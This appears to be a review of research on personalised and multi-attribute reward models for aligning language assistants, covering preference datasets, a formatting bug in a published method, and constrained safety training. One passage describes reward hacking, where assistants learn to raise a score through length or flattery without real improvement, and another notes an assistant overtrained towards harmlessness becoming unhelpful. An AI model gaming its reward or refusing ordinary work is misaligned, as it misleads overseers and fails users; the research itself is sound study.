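The shared score also carried over well from one group of people to another. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves, a score fitted to one half correctly predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own score. But a score fitted to another dataset, PRISM, correctly predicted only 59.8% of Community Alignment choices, fewer than the off-the-shelf model did. The datasets differ in their participants, prompts and responses, so we can't tell from this result whose tastes differ.

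### Would the method have noticed personal tastes?

Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could detect personal tastes, because a method that can't would find that tastes add nothing even when they matter. They created 60 artificial raters with known tastes, each liking some qualities and disliking others, so that raters disagreed about 37% of the pairs. A shared score predicted 52% of these raters' choices, while each rater's own score predicted 91%.

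The other control used real pairs of responses from PRISM. The researchers removed any existing preference along one direction in the reward model's internal representation, then gave half the people a preference for that direction and the other half a preference against it. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the added preferences to 0.83 with them.

Both tests were easier than the real task. The artificial raters made no mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs that a rater was nearly indifferent about. The planted preference divided people into two exactly opposite camps, and the weakest one reported was half as large as a typical difference between two responses. Even among the artificial raters, the method matched only about half to their own tastes rather than someone else's.

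The null result is therefore good evidence against strong, simple differences of the kind the researchers planted. Real tastes could be weaker, change with the topic, or depend on features that the underlying reward model barely represents. The last is plausible because the model's developers trained it to give one score for everybody. Eldagla and colleagues say their result concerns what their method can recover from these data and doesn't show that individual preferences are absent.

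### Earlier gains and a formatting bug

The same approach had looked much more promising in 2025, when Bose and colleagues reported that their low-rank model, LoRe, predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM, against 62.5% for a pooled model. But when Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses. A model could therefore pick the winner from the formatting alone. Fixing this cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it was built on. According to Eldagla and colleagues, Bose's team indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published figures.

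The published results already showed signs that LoRe relied on something that was the same for everyone. Its advantage was larger on PRISM (8.5 points), with fewer than four examples per person, than on a set of Reddit summaries with 100 examples per person (5.6 points). It was also equally accurate for new people and for people it had trained on. It is unclear why the pooled model still scored only 62.5%, since it presumably received the same brackets.

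A newer method claims gains on the same three datasets. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each person's tastes as a bell curve instead of a point. The curve is wide when the person has made few choices or inconsistent ones, and the model then relies less on its estimate. They also reran LoRe with their own setup:

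| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pooled model | LoRe, rerun | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | Simulated users | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 examples per person | Real people | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | Real people | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

The largest gain is for the simulated users in PersonalLLM. Each simulated user is a weighted mix of the same ten reward models, so these users differ only in their weights, as the method assumes people do. Their choices also contain no random error. A gain on PersonalLLM therefore shows that a method works when its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence about how well the method predicts real people's choices.

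The gains of about two points for real people may not come entirely from knowing their tastes, because the new method also uses a different training objective, which gives less influence to uncertain examples. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary objective, accuracy fell to 58.2% on PRISM, below the pooled model, and to 61.1% on the Reddit summaries, about the same as the pooled model. Only simulated users still clearly benefited. Removing one part of a system designed to work as a whole can make the rest work less well, so this comparison probably understates the value of the personal weights. Giving each person someone else's weights would be a better test.

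Shenfeld and colleagues also relied mainly on simulated judgments, but they tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses so that the model could learn their tastes, then compared 15 personalised responses with GPT-4o's default ones. The personalised responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). However, the default responses are a weak comparison, because personalisation may have made some changes that nearly everyone would like.

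### A lasting taste for length

Chen and colleagues found better evidence that people's tastes differ, though the differences hardly helped prediction. They estimated how strongly each PRISM participant's ratings depended on 12 features of the text, and how much of the variation in these weights persisted across a person's conversations. The weight on length varied most between people. On average, a response one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, and the standard deviation of this weight between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses.

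The evidence for this lasting variation depends on the statistical model, because a second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm it. But people's comments also suggest it, since participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

Measuring one person's weights is much harder than showing that weights vary between people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at 0.02 on average. In their simulations, real differences of the estimated size produced correlations about this low, because the median participant had only six conversations. The simulated correlation for length was 0.044. From that figure, we calculate with the standard psychometric formula for lengthening a test that each person would need roughly 65 conversations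 for half the variation in estimated length weights to reflect real differences.

It is therefore not surprising that personal information barely improved predictions. These additions changed the pooled model's accuracy of 65.8% by:

| Addition to the pooled model | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's written feedback in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's liking for particular AI models | +0.13 |
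| The person's own weights on text features | −0.02 |
| The person's stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible pooled model | +1.11 |

Of the personal additions, only written feedback had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and that interval wasn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The highest upper bound of any interval was a gain of only 0.30 points. The personal weights improved predictions of the numerical ratings, much as fitting a separate line for each rater did in *PEBS*, but not predictions of which response a person would prefer.

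### The same people, two years later

Personalised training could still produce responses that people like more, even if it barely improves predictions about existing ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting PRISM participants back two years after they gave their ratings. The researchers had trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and another that also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The 530 people who returned, from 52 countries, talked to both without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to a version with a description of them in its prompt.

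| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training alone produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal codes added a small but statistically significant 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. Their advantage in first choices fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction), and the versions with and without the codes didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a whole conversation.

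Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already personalise responses to some extent, because people with different tastes ask different questions. A model can learn what suits each kind of question without data on who is asking. Outdated preferences are a less likely explanation for the small gap, since 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave still matched what they wanted.

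The experiment also gives a reason to distrust results from simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's profile, and ranked the same four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its rankings closely matched the participants' on average, but they put pooled training ahead of personalised training, reversing the small difference the study was designed to measure.

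### Does age matter or not?

HUMAINE seems to give conflicting accounts of how much demographics matter. Petrova and colleagues found that, among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Yet Prolific later reported that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge.

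The 1% figure comes from how much people wrote in their optional comments. Prolific also found almost no association between demographic groups and the patterns of agreement among a person's five answers. Neither analysis measures which model a person prefers, so neither contradicts a difference in rankings.

The findings would be compatible even if both were about choices. Suppose 55% of younger people prefer model A to model B, and 45% of older people do. If the two groups are the same size, age explains 1% of the variance in individual choices, and knowing someone's age raises the accuracy of a prediction only from 50% to 55%. But the two groups rank the models in opposite order. When many models are this close, as they are in the middle of HUMAINE's leaderboard, a small difference in preference can move a model several places. Prolific gives much the same explanation for differences between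 countries.

Prolific thinks that stable styles of judging matter more than demographics. It found that people tend to repeat the same patterns of answers, and it sorted 2,386 people with at least five comparisons each into five types. The largest were "selective reasoners" (about 40%) and "decisive sweepers" (about 27%). However, five comparisons are not many for classifying a person, and clustering can divide a continuous range into types that don't exist.

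A person's history helped predict whether they would declare a tie, but not which model they would choose. Including it raised the score for predicting ties from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So HUMAINE's best evidence for a lasting personal difference is about how willing people are to pick a winner, and people could differ in that while sharing the same ranking of responses.

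### Why a real difference may add so little

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher predicted score. Someone who likes length twice as much as the average person will still prefer the longer of two otherwise equal responses, so knowing this taste doesn't change the prediction. Individual tastes change it only when each response is more appealing on some attributes and the person weights those attributes differently enough to reverse the average person's choice.

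Suppose half of all raters are like Ines and half are like Paul, and one pair in ten sets helpfulness against harmlessness by one point each. In the other nine pairs, the same response is better on both, so a shared score and a personal one predict the same winner. On the tenth pair, a shared score can do no better than a coin toss, while someone who knew the rater's weights would be right 73% of the time. Perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes would therefore raise overall accuracy by only 2.3 points. If we have to infer each rater's type from past choices, the gain is smaller:

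| Past choices between helpfulness and harmlessness | Accuracy on the next such pair | Gain over all pairs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 61% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.7 |
| Weights known exactly | 73% | 2.3 |

Collecting even five informative choices would take about 50 ordinary comparisons. The gain would also shrink if most people shared the same tastes. With nine raters like Ines for every one like Paul, knowing each rater's tastes perfectly would raise average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Yet accuracy for the raters like Paul would rise from 27% to 73% on the pairs where they differ from the majority. The average gain can therefore be tiny even when a shared score is usually wrong about a minority on the questions that divide people.

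The shortage of judgments is a better explanation for PRISM than for Community Alignment, where people made many more choices between deliberately varied responses. Length had no clear shared effect there, since the longer response won only 50.8% of the time. That could happen if half the people liked long responses and half disliked them, but Eldagla and colleagues allowed negative weights, so their model should have captured a strong split. Either people's tastes differed less than the variety of the responses would suggest, or the reward model's representation didn't capture the differences.

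Noise in people's choices makes any remaining differences harder to find. In PRISM-X, people rated and ranked the same four conversations, and they ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 68.8% of the time.

Researchers could learn more from the same number of judgments by choosing pairs in which each response is better on a different attribute. Using simulated judgments, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 comparisons, each chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weight a person gives each attribute, were as useful as more than 40 random ones. A study with real people could compare how well each person's own weights, a shared score and another person's weights predict that person's choices. This would separate personal taste from general improvements in the model.

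## What do reward models with several scores gain over a single score?

Reward models that score each attribute separately seem to be no better than single-score models at predicting which response people prefer when both learn from the same data and start from the same language model. The main advantage of separate scores is control. Developers can change the balance between attributes or set a limit on harm, and they have a better chance of noticing when training makes responses longer without making them better.

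### Learning from ratings instead of choices

The simplest design, attribute regression, trains a reward model to predict people's ratings. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues gave a language model an extra layer that outputs five numbers for each response, one for each attribute people rated. Training reduces the squared difference between each number and the human rating, which runs from 0 to 4. If people gave a response 3 for correctness and the model predicts 2.5, the squared error is 0.25.

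To get a single number for training an assistant, the researchers combined three of the scores:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The weights in this sum were chosen because they best separated the better responses from the worse ones in RewardBench, so a good RewardBench result for the sum is not an independent test of the weights.

One clear advantage of ratings over choices is that scores trained on ratings have a fixed meaning (4 is perfectly helpful), so developers can discard every response below a certain level. The Bradley-Terry model, which is trained on choices, uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so a response that scores 4 may be worse than one that scores 2 for another prompt. But a model that predicts only helpfulness ratings has the same advantage, so it comes from using ratings, not from having several scores.

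### The same data with one score or five

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made the most direct comparison. The people who rated HelpSteer2's responses on five attributes had also said which response in each pair they preferred, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers could therefore train several kinds of reward model on the same prompts and responses, always starting from Llama 3.1 70B:

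| What the model learned from | Scores per response | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | 5 | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 1 | 93.0% |
| Choices | 1 | 91.5% |
| Choices and how strong they were | 1 | 92.7% |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then choices and their strength | 1 | 93.7% |

The model that predicted five attributes did slightly worse on RewardBench than the one that predicted only helpfulness. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs, so an accuracy near 93% has a margin of error of about one point. The extra scores may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that they improved it.

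More detailed labels seem to have helped more. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points when training gave a "much better" choice three times as much weight as a "slightly better" one. Requiring a bigger gap in scores for a stronger preference gave no improvement over training on the choices alone. Training on the helpfulness ratings first and then on the choices added another point. The ratings and choices don't fully overlap, since people still consistently preferred one of two responses with the same helpfulness rating 45.5% of the time.

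The quality of the data made a far bigger difference than any of this. In their HelpSteer2 work, Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B on the original HelpSteer dataset to predict the same five attributes. It scored 66.1% on RewardBench, compared with 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, which has fewer responses, but more varied ones with less noisy ratings. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with a 340-billion-parameter one raised the score to 92.0%.

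### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed sum can't give more weight to safety when a request is dangerous. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, addressed this with a model called ArmoRM. They took an existing single-score reward model, removed its output layer and froze the rest. They then built the new model in three steps:

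1. They trained a new output layer to predict 19 attributes, using ratings from eight datasets.
2. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, chosen so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity.
3. They trained a gate, a small network that reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

The gate learned from ordinary pairwise choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula. It might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety a weight of 0.1 for a limerick, but 0.2 and 0.8 for a question about drug doses. A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would total 2.8 for the first prompt and 1.4 for the second.

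The second step was necessary because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. Since the gate can't use negative weights, the total would have favoured long responses too. But the correction may penalise an answer that is long because it is complete, and it removes the correlation with verbosity only on average, in the one dataset the researchers used to set it.

ArmoRM combines its scores into one number, which an ordinary reward model could in principle learn to produce too. Unlike an ordinary reward model, ArmoRM lets developers inspect and change the weight on each score.

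On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0% and the single-score model it was built from scored 83.6%. ArmoRM also learned from new ratings and more choices, so this comparison isn't a fair test of having more scores. Some of that data came from the language model GPT-4, as did some of RewardBench's correct answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that this kind of overlap can affect results. Their best model was within 2.2 points of a rival on the harder chat questions with human answers, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those with GPT-4 answers. They suspect that the rival had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

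ArmoRM has not kept its lead on newer tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared many reward models on five benchmarks. ArmoRM averaged 62.3%, while FsfairX, the single-score model that supplied its frozen part, averaged 64.3%. ArmoRM was 3.6 points ahead on the second version of RewardBench but 5.6 points behind on RMB. The paper also used each model to train the same assistant, whose score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM and to 73.6 with FsfairX.

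The same study introduces a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single estimate. A version that scores 19 attributes averaged 66.2%, and a version with one score averaged 65.8%. Their training data differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect a large benefit from more scores. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model with a single score and a much larger training set, had by far the best result, at 76.9%.

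### Several attributes behind one output

Extra outputs may add so little partly because single-score models already represent several attributes internally. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of thousands of numbers, and its score is a weighted sum of that list. Suppose the list contained only helpfulness and harmlessness, and the score was 0.75 × helpfulness + 0.25 × harmlessness. A response with values of 2 and 2 would get the same score as one with values of 3 and −1, but anyone who could read the lists could tell the responses apart.

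In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such information with MRMBench, a benchmark that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict people's labels from the model's internal list of numbers. With two possible labels per attribute, the classifier for the reward model FsfairX was right 83.2% of the time about harmlessness and 69.8% about correctness, compared with 77.1% and 61.8% for a baseline built on the same language model, Llama 3 8B.

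A reward model with one output can encode several attributes, and training it on overall preferences seems to make some of them easier for a classifier to detect. But the baseline's results suggest that much of this information was already in the language model. A classifier's success also doesn't show that the reward model uses an attribute in its score. The model may encode whether a response is harmful but give that almost no weight.

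Some of the accuracies are less impressive than they look. Five reward models of different sizes all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, most likely because the classifier gave nearly every response the more common label.

No model did well on all six attributes compared with the other models, which Huo and colleagues take as a reason to train reward models on several objectives. They also trained assistants with ten reward models and found that a reward model's accuracy on each attribute correlated above 0.8 with how well its assistant did on that attribute. However, the reward models had learned from different amounts of data, ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 choices. More data would probably improve both the reward models' accuracy and the assistants, so the correlation doesn't show that an assistant gets better at an attribute because its reward model encodes that attribute well.

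Models with several scores may also process responses differently from single-score models. *reward-lens* (2026) traces how the gap between two responses' scores develops through a model's layers. In an earlier single-score Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through, whichever attribute distinguished the responses. In ArmoRM, which has several scores, the gap reached that point sooner on average, but the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The two models also had different training data, so the number of scores may not be the cause.

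### A limit instead of a weight

With a separate measure of harm, developers can steer an assistant by the rule that no amount of extra helpfulness makes up for a dangerous answer. They can't set this rule with a single score, even though that score may predict most choices correctly.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on people's helpfulness choices and a cost model on their harmlessness choices. A limit on cost requires a fixed zero point, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't have. The cost model therefore also learned from labels that said whether each response was harmful at all. Harmful responses should get a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero. The ideal assistant then has the highest possible reward, R, with every response meeting the condition

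C ≤ 0

where C is the response's cost.

To see how a limit differs from a weighted sum, take the person who wants to come off a sedative again, with new scores for the three possible answers:

| Response | Reward | Cost | R − C | R − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full schedule of doses | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Outline with a warning | 3 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Referral to a doctor | 1 | −3 | 4 | 7 |

The limit rules out the full schedule, and the outline has the higher reward of the two remaining answers. No weighted sum would choose the outline, because the full schedule scores highest if the weight on cost is below 1.4 and the referral scores highest if it is above.

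Dai and colleagues found it too hard to guarantee that every response met the limit, so they limited the *average* cost instead, which is a much weaker requirement. An assistant that gave the full schedule 60% of the time and the referral 40% of the time would have an average cost of zero. Its average reward would be 5.2, compared with 3 for always giving the outline, so training would favour it even though most of its answers would be harmful. Developers can guard against this by requiring an average well below zero, and the final Safe RLHF assistant gave few harmful responses, but a limit on the average still allows a rare, very harmful answer.

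Training enforces the limit by maximising R − λC, where the weight λ changes during training. If the average cost is too high, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the average is low enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Safe RLHF therefore still uses a weighted sum at each moment, but it uses the limit to find the weight automatically.

Dai and colleagues compared this changing weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one attribute but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the changing weight. They didn't test weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist. But finding it would take several training runs, and a developer would have to repeat the search for each new model.

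The limit is also only as reliable as the cost model. A version trained on data from all three rounds of the project correctly classified about 86% of responses as safe or harmful.

### Adjusting the balance after training

Safe RLHF has given mixed results on other models. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three language models, using GPT-4o to rate the results. With Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant scored 5.9 for helpfulness and 8.4 for harmlessness, close to the best method on both. With Mistral 7B, it scored 8.5 for harmlessness but only 3.4 for helpfulness, compared with 4.7 to 5.0 for the other methods. Liang and colleagues blame too much emphasis on harmlessness. In principle, λ should fall before that happens, so the problem probably lies in the training or the cost model rather than in the idea of a limit.

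They propose leaving the balance open until training is over. They train one copy of the assistant to prefer more helpful responses and another to prefer less helpful ones, then subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's. The result is a "preference vector" for helpfulness. They make one for harmlessness in the same way and add both to the original model:

new model = original + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector

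A developer can then change a and b without further training. Liang and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness shifted smoothly as a and b changed. With both set to 1, the Llama 3.1 8B assistant scored 6.1 for helpfulness and 8.0 for harmlessness, slightly more helpful and slightly less harmless than the Safe RLHF version. Each copy learned through direct preference optimization, so the method still relies on a single scale for each attribute but keeps the two scales separate.

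Keeping objectives separate can also help during training. Each training step involves calculating which change to the model's parameters would improve each attribute fastest. Suppose there are only two parameters, and the best change is (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. The equally weighted average is (1.5, 0.5). To find how much a step helps an attribute, we multiply the step by that attribute's best change, number by number, and add the results. The average step gives 6 for helpfulness but −1 for harmlessness, so harmlessness gets worse. A step of (0.5, 1) would improve both, giving 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness.

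Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for such steps. Their method starts from the weighted average and searches nearby for a step that does more for the attribute making the least progress. It limits the correction so that an attribute the developer gave little weight can't dominate. In tests on summarisation and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, the method gave better trade-offs than other methods that train directly on choices.

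### Noticing when a score rises for the wrong reason

Training an assistant to score higher often produces responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Separate scores could reveal this. Suppose the total score is 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × length, and it rises from 2.8 to 3.2 during training. The separate scores could show that correctness stayed at 3 while length rose from 2 to 4. A developer who saw only the total might think the assistant had improved.

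Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether attribute scores also help to prevent reward hacking. They optimised a small assistant against various reward models, using prompts unlike those the reward models had learned from. They did this both by reinforcement learning and by generating up to 405 responses and keeping the one with the highest score. In place of human judges, they used a larger reward model that took no part in the training.

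Giving a reward model separate scores for length and quality didn't stop the larger model's ratings from falling during reinforcement learning. Combining a single-score model with a separate five-attribute model kept the ratings rising. But the combination was worse than an ordinary single-score model at picking the best of many responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think the five-attribute model made the combination worse because it had much less training data.

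They solved this by training both kinds of output on one shared model, so that the choices and the attribute ratings shaped the same internal representation. This model did best in both tests. It did about as well when they ignored its attribute scores after training and used only the single score. The attribute ratings had evidently improved the model during training, so this is another gain from richer labels that doesn't depend on using several scores.

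They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a high single score from such a model guarantees a minimum *average* attribute score. But an average can hide a serious failure on one attribute, since ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 still average 3.2.

Huo and colleagues found a way to check a single-score model using its internal representations. They used the labelled responses in MRMBench to find typical representations for each attribute. During reinforcement learning, they discarded any response whose representation was far from all of these, since its score might depend on something unknown. The resulting assistant beat the original one in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. These figures come from a single training run for each method.

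None of these experiments measured flattery. A separate flattery score might reveal that an assistant was becoming more sycophantic, but only if developers thought to include one.

### Arbitrary weights and attributes nobody listed

Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell from the data how much weight each deserves. If we swap their weights of 0.65 and 0.8, the new weighted sum of the two ratings correlates with the old one at 0.999. So the exact weights make almost no difference for ordinary responses. They could matter much more after training, which may push the assistant towards unusual responses that score high on one attribute and low on the other.

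A list of attributes also leaves things out. HelpSteer2 has no rating for flattery, so if raters like flattering responses, the reward model will learn to score them as more helpful. Adding a score for an attribute doesn't help if raters can't judge it, as is often the case with honesty.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model to choose the dimensions. It reads pairs of options, gives reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. It then judges which option in a pair ranks higher on each dimension, and a separate Bradley-Terry model for each dimension turns these judgments into scores. The researchers find the direction in a numerical representation of the text that best matches each set of scores. They then predict a person's choices from a weighted combination of the dimensions, and the person can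 correct what the model has inferred about them.

In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, these dimensions improved predictions of people's choices, and participants' corrections improved the predictions further. For AI responses, 15 named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation in the text representations, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible set of 15 dimensions would have captured about seven times as much of the variation in AI responses. Much of the missing variation may be irrelevant to approval, because responses also differ in topic. The researchers didn't test whether the named dimensions help to predict people's choices between AI responses.
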